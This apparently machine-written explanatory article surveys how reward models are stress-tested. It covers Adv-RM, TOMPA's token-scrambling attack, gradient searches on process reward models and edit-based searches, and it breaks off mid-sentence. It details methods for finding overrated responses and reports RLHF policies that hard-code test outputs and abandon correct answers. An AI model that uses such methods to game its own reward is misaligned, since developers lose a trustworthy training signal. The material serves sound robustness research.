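# Testing reward models with adaptive attacks and with transferred exploits

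## Reward models, exploits and two ways to look for them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in place of human graders in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

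A reward model gives some poor responses high scores, and the last step of RLHF trains the language model to produce whatever scores well, including those poor responses. Researchers look for these mistakes in two ways. They can check whether poor responses that earned high scores from other reward models also score well on the one being tested, or they can search that model directly for its own mistakes. The two tests can give very different results for the same model.

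### How a reward model learns its scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small linear layer on top and reading one number from that layer at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). Each training example pairs a response y⁺ that a labeller chose for a prompt x with a response y⁻ that the labeller rejected. The labellers are human annotators, a prompted language model or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

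The data contain no target scores, only winners and losers. To learn scores from them, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

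loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss function subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, converts the gap into the probability that the labeller would make that choice, and penalises the network more when that probability is lower. If both responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13.

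The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the result, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. The definition of an exploit below therefore compares two responses instead of setting a threshold for a single response's score.

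The loss also doesn't capture why a response won. If longer answers won more often in the data, a network can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) adds that human labels are expensive, which keeps the datasets small and makes accidental patterns, such as the one between length and winning, easier to learn.

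The same literature also discusses process reward models and LLM judges, which are related to the standard reward model. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, and its user has to combine the step scores into one, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses. It has no special training for this.

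### What training does with the scores

In the last step of RLHF the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective has two terms:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). The result is large when the policy often writes text that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number β controls how strongly this difference is penalized, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

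The penalty slows the drift towards exploits without ruling it out. As Lambert derives, the policy that exactly maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and the reward model scores one a single point higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often (e¹⁰). A response that the starting model almost never writes can make up most of the ideal policy's output if its score is high enough. Real training stops well short of this ideal and can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so a policy may never find a given mistake in the reward model. Whether it does depends on the prompts, the length of training and the size of β.

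When a policy finds such responses, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lambert's examples are verbose, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

### Exploits and the gold judgement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, define a successful attack by two inequalities. Write R for the reward model under test and G for the gold judgement, the assessment that the study treats as the truth about quality. An attack succeeds if it produces two responses to the same prompt such that

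R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) while G(x, y₁) < G(x, y₂)

The first response, y₁, is an exploit when the reward model ranks it above the second but the gold judgement ranks it below. The attack success rate is the share of prompts, or of attempts, that produce an exploit.

The definition is loose when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, because the inequalities can hold by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter test for experiments with a simulated gold judgement. The exploit must score above the average for ordinary responses on the reward model, and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary responses on the gold judgement. On one set of test prompts, TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded 18.8% of the time under the original definition and never under the stricter test.

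G stands for human values, which nobody can query directly, so each study needs a substitute. In synthetic experiments, the substitute is another reward model. Researchers relabel the training data with it and fit smaller reward models to the new labels, so they know the "true" score of every response. These scores are exact and inexpensive to obtain, but they come from a single network and may not match human values. For attacks on publicly released reward models, Bukharin and colleagues used two LLM judges, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, and four human annotators. Against one of these models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the same attack succeeded 83% of the time according to the humans, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Part of the gap may come from procedure, since an LLM judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses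 was swapped. The researchers also warn that the exploits may mislead the LLM judges, in which case the low figures understate the attack's success.

Mathematics allows a firmer test for exploits. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) starts from correct solutions to school arithmetic problems and counts an edit as an exploit only if it makes the final answer wrong, by exact match, while raising the score of the whole solution. This test needs no judge, but it works only for problems that have an answer to match.

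### A stored set and a fresh search

A fixed exploit set is a collection of exploits that testers run unchanged on every reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a recent one, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one. For the professional part, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses. The language model GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to contain a specified flaw at about the same length, and law students reviewed the results. The gold judgement for each pair therefore follows from how the pair was made. Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs and measured how often each model scored the good response higher. The averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, so between 16% and 32% of the flawed responses worked as exploits, depending on the model.

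A set like this takes little compute to run, since the tester only has to score each response once. The tester uses the same items for every model, so if one model fails on 16% of them and another on 32%, the difference comes from the models.

An adaptive attack runs a new search for exploits on each finished reward model and takes into account any defence the model has. The search may train a second language model to write bad answers that score highly, or it may try out tokens and edits one after another. It is adaptive because the scores of the model under test guide it. An adaptive attack takes more compute than testing with transferred exploits. Bukharin and colleagues report about 12 hours on 16 GPUs to train one attacker. The results are also harder to compare across models, because a low success rate can mean that the reward model is sound or that the search was badly tuned or stopped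 early.

### The transfer matrix

One table can hold the results of both tests. An evaluator runs the same kind of search on each of several reward models, then tries every resulting response on every model. Each row is a source model, on which the search ran, and each column is a target model, on which the responses were tried. Each entry gives the share of prompts for which the response found on the source model is an exploit on the target model. The diagonal entries, where source and target are the same, give the success rate of the search on each model. The other entries measure transferred exploits.

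With two reward models, A and B, and invented numbers, the matrix might look like this:

| Source model | Target: A | Target: B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 6% |
| **B** | 8% | 85% |

Suppose B's developers test it with a stored set of exploits found on A. The exploits succeed on 6% of prompts, so the developers conclude that B is robust. A search on B itself might succeed on 85% of prompts, or on only 5%. The stored exploits could give the same 6% in either case, so the developers can't tell from that result whether B would withstand a direct search.

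A high number off the diagonal can show that a reward model is weak, but transfer results are poor evidence that a model is strong. If A's exploits had worked on B for 60% of prompts, anyone attacking B could have reached 60% by copying them, without any search.

If a study replays only the responses that succeeded on the source model, every diagonal entry in such a table is 100% by construction, so the study has to report the search's success rate elsewhere. Some papers swap the rows and columns. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), which studies image classifiers, puts targets in the rows and sources in the columns.

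### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

For any prompt there is a vast collection of responses that an attacker might submit, and a fixed set contains one of them, or a handful. If a stored response works, then at least one working exploit exists for that prompt. If none of the stored responses works, others may. The share of prompts on which the fixed set succeeds can therefore never exceed the share on which some exploit exists, and it can fall short by any amount. (This assumes a correct gold judgement. A mislabelled pair can count against a reward model that ranked it properly.)

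*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formally defines an image classifier's adversarial risk as its average loss when each input takes its worst permitted form. Nobody can compute that worst form exactly, so evaluators run an attack and measure the loss it causes, which is at most the true risk. The paper calls the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A low measured loss can therefore mean either that the model has few weaknesses or that the attack misses them. One classifier in the paper lost almost no accuracy to transferred attacks, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

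A reward model's accuracy can vary widely within a single benchmark. In RewardHackBench, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good response in every pair of one broken-reasoning category, but in only 21% of pairs in the category where the flawed response omits necessary caveats. A benchmark without that second category would not have revealed the model's worst failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own test, which applies 28 transformations, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to the items of an existing benchmark. They designed the transformations by hand without targeting a particular model, and they expect transformations learned against a specific model to degrade its performance more.

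Enlarging the set can still leave a severe exploit undiscovered. Shihab and Afrin divide the possible attacks into cells by type and size and consider what remains after testers have found and repaired the exploits in most cells. They prove that the share of cells covered can limit the average severity of the remaining exploits but cannot by itself limit the worst case, because a single uncovered cell may contain the most severe exploit. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, the worst remaining exploit was equally severe at 55% and 82% coverage, and at 96% it still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

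They also give the conditions for a real upper bound. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance between attacks, every possible attack lies within r of a tested one, and no tested attack has a severity above ε, then the worst case is at most ε + L·r. To apply this to free text, testers would need a meaningful measure of distance between responses and trustworthy values for L and r. Shihab and Afrin concede that their grid of 25 edit types does not cover natural language in this way.

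The same reasoning applies to the diagonal of the transfer matrix, because an adaptive attack is also a finite search and a better one may find more. In the image-classifier experiments of *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, models trained by reinforcement learning resisted attacks that followed their own gradients, but adversarial images made on conventionally trained models still lowered their accuracy. In such cases an off-diagonal entry exceeds the diagonal one, and the highest number in a model's column is the best available estimate of its weakness.

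## Training an attacker against one reward model

One way to run an adaptive attack is to train a second language model, the attacker policy, to write exploits. The training works like the last step of RLHF, except that the researchers want the model to write bad responses that score highly instead of good responses.

Reinforcement learning suits this search because it needs only a score for each finished response. To attack an image classifier, researchers can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, but text is made of separate tokens, and no tiny change turns one word into another. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a language model to write prompts that drew harmful answers from a chat model. A trained attacker can also write exploits for prompts outside its training set,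 while an attack such as TextFooler has to search again for every response.

An exploit must have a high score and low quality, but the score from the model under test establishes only the first. If researchers train a policy on the score alone, the policy may learn to write better answers. Bukharin and colleagues tried this as a baseline in their synthetic experiments. They trained a policy for 150 steps, three times as many as produced the best answers, and only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts met their strict test for an exploit. It often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

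A successful attacker therefore needs something else to push it towards low-quality responses. Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' attack, uses a second reward model for this. TOMPA, Zhang and colleagues' attack, scrambles the attacker's tokens so that every response is nonsense from the start.

### Adv-RM: two reward models that disagree

Adv-RM takes four inputs: the reward model under test (R₁), a second reward model (R₂), a set of prompts and a language model to train as the attacker. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make scores from different models comparable. Their attackers all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model.

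The method assumes that two reward models agree about familiar kinds of response but may disagree about unfamiliar ones, because their training data do not determine how to score those. Unfamiliar responses are also likely to be poor, since the training data consist mostly of sensible answers. In a synthetic experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, which produced much larger disagreements, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of low quality only when it is large.

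The simplest objective would be to maximise the gap between the two scores. However, two reward models can also disagree about a good response if one scores it as excellent and the other as merely decent, and the attacker would gain by writing it. Adv-RM therefore multiplies the second score by a number λ greater than 1 (8, 10 or 12 in the experiments) and trains the attacker to

maximise R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

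The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁, the model under test, gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The attacker's response therefore has to score above this average under R₁, and the attacker gets the highest reward when R₂ scores the response very low.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number per response, so Bukharin and colleagues turned the constraint into a reward with two cases:

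- if R₁(x, y) > T(x), the reward is R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)
- otherwise, the reward is R₁(x, y) − C

The constant C is a penalty that is meant to give every response below the threshold a lower reward than any response above it. The appendix lists C as −25, but the formula subtracts C, so the intended value is apparently 25. Below the threshold, the reward depends only on R₁, so the attacker first learns to raise its score on R₁, the model under test. Once it clears the threshold, it can get a much higher reward by lowering its score on R₂.

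The table below applies the formula to four responses to one prompt, with λ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0.2. The scores are invented.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10·R₂ | Adv-RM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Excellent answer | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Answer with gibberish in the middle | 0.4 | −2.2 | 2.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
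| Pure nonsense | −2.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 | −27.0 |

If the attacker maximised the plain difference, the excellent answer would earn the most. If it maximised the weighted difference without a threshold, pure nonsense would earn the most, but that is not an exploit because R₁ also gives it a low score. With the full formula, the highest reward goes to the answer with gibberish in the middle, the only bad response of the four that R₁ scores above the threshold.

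### Training and filtering

Bukharin and colleagues trained the attacker with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker writes four responses to each prompt, and the algorithm calculates each response's reward minus the average reward of the other three. In the example, the answer with gibberish in the middle earned 22.4 and the other three averaged −13.7, so its result is +36.1. The ordinary answer gets −2.0, the excellent answer −4.4 and the pure nonsense −29.7. The algorithm then makes responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. Over many prompts, the attacker increasingly writes text that scores well on R₁ and badly on R₂.

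The researchers filter the responses that the attacker wrote during training. They keep a response if its R₁ score is above the threshold and its weighted difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. In a normal distribution, about 2.5% of values lie that far above the average. Suppose the starting model's responses have an average weighted difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 9. The answer with gibberish is then 22.4 / 9 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the filter keeps it.

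Neither the training nor the filter uses a gold judgement, so annotators only have to check the finished exploits. Without gold judgements, the attack also depends on R₂ to detect bad responses.

### How often Adv-RM succeeds

For the synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained two small reward models, R₁ and R₂, on the same data in different random orders. A larger reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, provided the gold judgement. The attacker generated four responses to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers kept the one with the largest weighted difference. On training prompts, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time under the standard definition of an exploit and 92.9% under the strict one. On test prompts, it succeeded every time under both definitions.

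Attacks that rewrite existing answers did much worse. TextFooler reached 9.6% on the training prompts under the standard definition and 0% under the strict one. StyleAdv, which had a language model rewrite answers in styles such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose, never succeeded. Researchers designed both attacks to change a classifier's output while barely changing the text's meaning. An answer with the same meaning usually has about the same quality, so it seldom ranks much lower under the gold judgement.

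Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of Adv-RM one at a time and measured success under the strict definition. The rate fell from 92.9% to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to 0% without the threshold. The invented scores above suggest why the threshold matters. Without it, an attacker can earn a large reward by writing text that both models score very low, which is not an exploit.

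The researchers then attacked three publicly released reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs of good and bad responses. Human annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The success rates below are based on their judgments.

| Reward model under test | Second reward model | Adv-RM | Over-trained policy | TextFooler | Responses that scored too high |
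|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repetitions of the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house model | 83% | 24% | 13% | Long texts with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Texts without punctuation |

With so few samples, the standard error on the 83% and 79% figures is more than 5 points, so the gap between the two Nemotron models could easily be due to chance. The lead over the other methods is much larger, and it holds for both LLM judges on all three models.

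Bukharin and colleagues found that the attacker learned a different exploit for each reward model, and that these exploits transferred weakly or not at all to the other models.

### Exploits that both reward models score highly

Adv-RM cannot find a response that scores too high on both of its reward models, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose both models favour long answers, and a long, empty answer scores 2.0 on each. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward is 2.0 − 20.0 = −18.0, less than for the ordinary good answer in the example. Training therefore steers the attacker away from this exploit, however much R₁ overrates it.

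How much this matters depends on how similar the two models are. In the synthetic experiments they had the same training data, so both could have learned any accidental pattern in it. The choice of R₂ also affects tests of transfer. When the attacker trains on the Skywork model with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as R₂, it learns to write responses that score low on the Nemotron model, so few of them are likely to transfer to that model.

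*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares exploits from Adv-RM with exploits from its own attacker, the Hacker. Beigi and colleagues retrained reward models on each kind of exploit and used them in RLHF. With Llama-3.1-8B, when a user disagreed with a correct answer, the policies gave it up 47.6% of the time after retraining on Adv-RM's exploits and 43.1% after retraining on the Hacker's. On programming tasks, the policies cheated on the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, 36.4% of the time with Adv-RM and 32.3% with the Hacker. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the Hacker finds more targeted exploits, and they attribute Adv-RM's weakness on such behaviour to biases that its two reward models share. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they measured the policies' behaviour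 and not which exploits each attacker had missed.

The Hacker trains against a small classifier, the Auditor, instead of a second reward model. The Auditor reads the internal activations of the reward model under test and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker learns to maximise

R(x, y) + λ_A · log A(x, y) − β · KL( Hacker ‖ starting model )

The logarithm subtracts only 0.1 if the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine, but 4.6 if it gives a 1% chance. The Hacker therefore has to find high-scoring responses that the Auditor also rates as likely to be genuine. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest attempts. The KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible, so the Hacker does not settle on degenerate strings.

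The objective doesn't reward low quality, so some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues use the preference data to separate these from exploits. For each prompt, they compute the direction from the rejected response's activations to those of the chosen response, and the direction from the rejected response's activations to those of the Hacker's response. If the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one but lies in a very different direction, they treat it as an exploit. This assumes that real improvements lie in roughly the same direction as the human choice, which may not hold for an unusual but excellent answer.

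*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to write reasoning steps that deceive a process reward model, while training the reward model alongside it.

### TOMPA: an attack on the tokens

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (the paper's current title), Zhang and colleagues present TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which exploits a detail of how a policy passes its responses to a reward model. The attack does not need a second reward model or an auditor.

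A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Different model families have different vocabularies, so the number 5,000 may stand for one word fragment in Llama and an unrelated one in Qwen. In ordinary RLHF, the software converts the policy's numbers back into text, and the reward model's tokenizer converts that text into its own numbers.

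TOMPA skips this conversion. In its simplest form, it passes the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model. If the policy is a Llama model and the reward model comes from the Qwen family, a fluent English answer reaches the reward model as a string of unrelated fragments. When both models share a vocabulary, the researchers get the same effect by shuffling the numbers once at random and keeping that shuffle throughout training. The mapping stays fixed in both cases, so the policy can learn which of its own tokens lead to high scores.

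Under this arrangement, the reward model receives nonsense even when the policy writes well, so a high-scoring response is very likely to be an exploit. Zhang and colleagues can therefore train on the score alone, with almost no need to select for low quality. Bukharin and colleagues' over-trained policy was also trained only on the score, but it could raise that score by writing good answers, an option TOMPA's attacker practically lacks.

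The attacker trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which resembles RLOO. For each prompt the policy writes eight responses, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (response's score − group average) / group standard deviation

The policy then becomes more likely to write responses with positive advantages. Because the formula compares responses only within a group, training can start even when all the scores are very low. If eight responses average −17, one that scores −15 has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

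Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty, which the current version of TOMPA leaves out. The penalty could not have kept the reward model's input readable, because it would hold the policy close to the fluent text of its starting model, which the mapping turns into nonsense.

### What TOMPA found

Zhang and colleagues trained attackers on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and tested them on 100 prompts from another dataset, with eight responses per prompt. They attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. The Llama-based version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and the Qwen-based one ranked sixth. An attack succeeded when a response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

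On the Llama-based reward model, GPT-5's answers had a mean reward of 17.5. When the researchers passed token numbers straight through, the attacker's responses averaged 33.6, and 98.0% of them scored higher than GPT-5's. With shuffled numbers, the attacker's mean reward rose to 43.8.

For the Qwen-based model, whose results are in an appendix, GPT-5's answers averaged 8.1. The attacker's responses averaged 16.9 with unchanged numbers, and 97.9% of them succeeded. With shuffled numbers, they averaged 14.8 and 92.9% succeeded. In the shuffled case, all eight responses failed on 6 of the 100 prompts. Those six prompts account for 48 of the 57 failures, so the attack almost always worked on the other 94.

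As a control, the researchers tested both reward models on strings of 2,048 random tokens. The strings averaged −3.4 on the Llama-based model and −7.9 on the Qwen-based one. None of them beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model, and 1% did on the Qwen-based one. Both reward models thus give low scores to most nonsense, and the attacker needed training to find the rare kinds that they score highly.

On the Llama-based model, the average reward started at about −17 and rose slowly for the first 500 training steps, then climbed quickly once the attacker had found a pattern that worked. Researchers who had stopped after 500 steps might have reported that the reward model resisted the attack. The full training run made ten passes through 10,000 prompts, with eight responses to each, for a total of 800,000 scored responses.

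The successful strings are repetitive. On the Qwen-based model they mix Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and fragments of code. On the Llama-based model they consist mostly of reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that stand for no word, and broken bits of text. The setup may explain part of this. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so the researchers replaced every token number beyond the end of Llama's vocabulary with its last entry, which is a reserved token.

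The length of the strings matters too. When Zhang and colleagues truncated them, both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions under 1,024 tokens. On the Llama-based model, one string scored about 7 at 1,792 tokens and more than 30 at the full 2,048. A tester who limited responses to 1,024 tokens would have missed these exploits.

### What the two attacks can and cannot find

TOMPA can expose a failure that many reward models share, which Adv-RM would miss if its second reward model had the same fault. But TOMPA finds only nonsense, because its mapping destroys both the words and their order. It therefore can't find exploits that need readable text, such as flattering answers, confident falsehoods or padded essays. Adv-RM's attacker writes ordinary text, so it can find some of these exploits as long as the second reward model scores them low.

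The two attacks also need different kinds of access. Adv-RM requires only the scores that two reward models give to a text. Zhang and colleagues describe TOMPA as a black-box attack because it uses no gradients or internal parameters, but the attacker has to send token IDs directly to the reward model, so someone who can submit only text could not run it in this form. An ordinary RLHF pipeline also converts responses to text and back, which may turn some of TOMPA's token sequences into different tokens with different scores.

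Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each reward model and mapping, and they report no test of whether strings found for one model also score highly on the other. The decoded strings for the two models look quite different, but a string can score highly on a model it was not designed for.

Neither attack can be relied on to find all of a reward model's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning makes successful responses more probable, so an attacker that finds one good trick tends to repeat it. Bukharin and colleagues note that Adv-RM's exploits are not very diverse, and Zhang and colleagues' attackers settled on a few repetitive patterns. An attacker that succeeds on every prompt may have found only one weakness, and developers who repair it would have to run a new search to check for others.

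## Searching one reward model through tokens, edits and named biases

Researchers can also search a reward model for exploits without training an attacker policy. These methods differ in how much access to the reward model they need and in what they produce.

| Search | Access to the model under test | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Score every possible one-token response | Scores | A complete ranking of the tokens |
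| Follow the model's gradients | Scores and internal parameters | A string of tokens that raises the scores of bad answers |
| Edit a bad answer in small steps | Scores, plus gradients for one type of edit | An edited bad answer that outscores a good one |
| Steer a language model while it writes | Scores for unfinished responses | Readable responses with the wrong score |
| Name a possible bias and test it | Scores or verdicts | A description of the bias, with examples |

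Like Adv-RM and TOMPA, each search needs some evidence that its high-scoring responses are bad. Most of the searches below start from a bad answer and try to raise its score without improving it.

### Scoring every one-token response

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, limited responses to a single token so that they could test all of them. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. There were about 256,000 tokens for a model built on Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Llama 3, including whole words, word fragments, emoji, pieces of computer code and blank space.

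Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the highest-ranked 2-billion-parameter model. Most of the models placed similarly on the leaderboard, but they ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. The researchers conclude that developers cannot treat reward models as interchangeable.

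Some scores are hard to defend. The smallest model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "felicity" 4.47, but it gave "pathologist" −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. As a reference standard, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where volunteers compare people, things and ideas that have Wikipedia pages. Against that standard, the reward models overrated common tokens and underrated references to some identity groups. The researchers suggest that the second bias may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful answers.

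This search scores every possible response of a given length, so it always finds the highest-scoring one for that prompt. But it is practical only for very short responses. A Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses, which would take six months to score at a thousand per second. The results also depend on the prompt. With the original question, the models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and a negatively worded question reversed this. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues switched to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace and may not find the highest-scoring response.

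### Following the gradient of a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to attack three process reward models: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and searched for one string of tokens that would raise the average score when added to all of them. The reasoning stays wrong whatever the string contains, so any rise in the score is undeserved.

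Tokens can't change by tiny amounts, but a reward model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that an optimiser can adjust. Tiwari and colleagues first added a single embedding that could take any values, and this substantially raised Skywork-1.5B's scores. However, such an embedding usually matches no real token, so no policy could write it.

To find real tokens, they gave each added position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusted the probabilities instead. The objective was to

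maximise [ average of R(q, τ ⊕ e) ] − λ · Ω(e), where Ω(e) = −Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢᵥ · log pᵢᵥ

Here q is the question, τ is the flawed solution, e is the added string and ⊕ joins strings. pᵢᵥ is the probability of token v at position i, and Ω is the entropy of these probabilities. A position contributes 0 to Ω if all its probability is on one token and 0.69 if two tokens have half each, so penalising Ω pushes every position towards a single token.

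The researchers raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations. If each of the 100 positions is split evenly between two tokens, the formula gives a penalty of only 0.007 at the start, so the optimiser can explore mixtures. By the end, the penalty for the same split is 6.9, far more than the optimiser could gain from a score that cannot exceed 1.

Tiwari and colleagues chose where to put the string based on how each model's step scores were combined into one score for the solution. For the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, they used the last step's score, so they put the string after the solution. For the Qwen model, which looks for the first error, they used the lowest step score. Tokens after the wrong step could not change that step's score, so they put the string between the question and the solution.

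The table gives the average score for the eight solutions used in the search. The last column gives the change in score when the researchers added the same 100-token string to eight other solutions, which were for problems from the 2025 competition.

| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 2025 problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
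| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack clearly worked on Skywork-1.5B. The string was mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and it was almost as effective on new problems as on those used to find it. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the small increase to the model's size, but the search may also have worked poorly. A single token lowered the score, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although a longer string gives an attacker more options. All the results come from eight solutions and one random seed.

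### Whether the Qwen model resisted the attack

The Qwen model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 under the attack, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the model "resists optimization entirely". But the search had to insert a fixed number of tokens, so it couldn't leave the solutions unchanged, which would have scored higher. The result shows that inserting tokens lowered the scores and that the optimiser didn't find a string that made up for the loss, though a better string may exist.

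Using the lowest step score as the overall score also makes the search harder. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, its overall score is 0.3. Raising the second step's score to 0.9 increases the overall score only to 0.4, because the third step is now the lowest. The gradient of a minimum depends only on the lowest step, so the optimiser gets no information about the other steps until one of them becomes the lowest. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score pushed others down. On the Skywork models, the attacker had to raise only the last step's score.

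Other results from the same paper suggest that the Qwen model is not robust. Without any attack, it gave the eight flawed solutions from 2024 an average score of 0.658. When the researchers deleted the question, the scores it gave fell by only 0.07 on average. When they trained a policy against it with reinforcement learning, the policy earned a near-perfect score by writing one introductory sentence with no mathematics. The gradient search could not have found that exploit, because it only added tokens to complete solutions.

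A poor match between the attack and the model therefore explains the low score after the attack better than robustness does. A fairer test would use a smooth approximation of the minimum, or a search that could delete steps as well as add tokens.

### Editing a rejected answer step by step

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked ordinary reward models by making many small edits to a bad response. They took prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones. An attack succeeded if an edited version of a rejected response scored higher than the chosen response. They left out prompts on which any of their models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, then sampled 100 of the rest, which gave them 300 rejected responses to attack.

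They used beam search, which develops several versions of a text at once and keeps the most promising. At each step, the search

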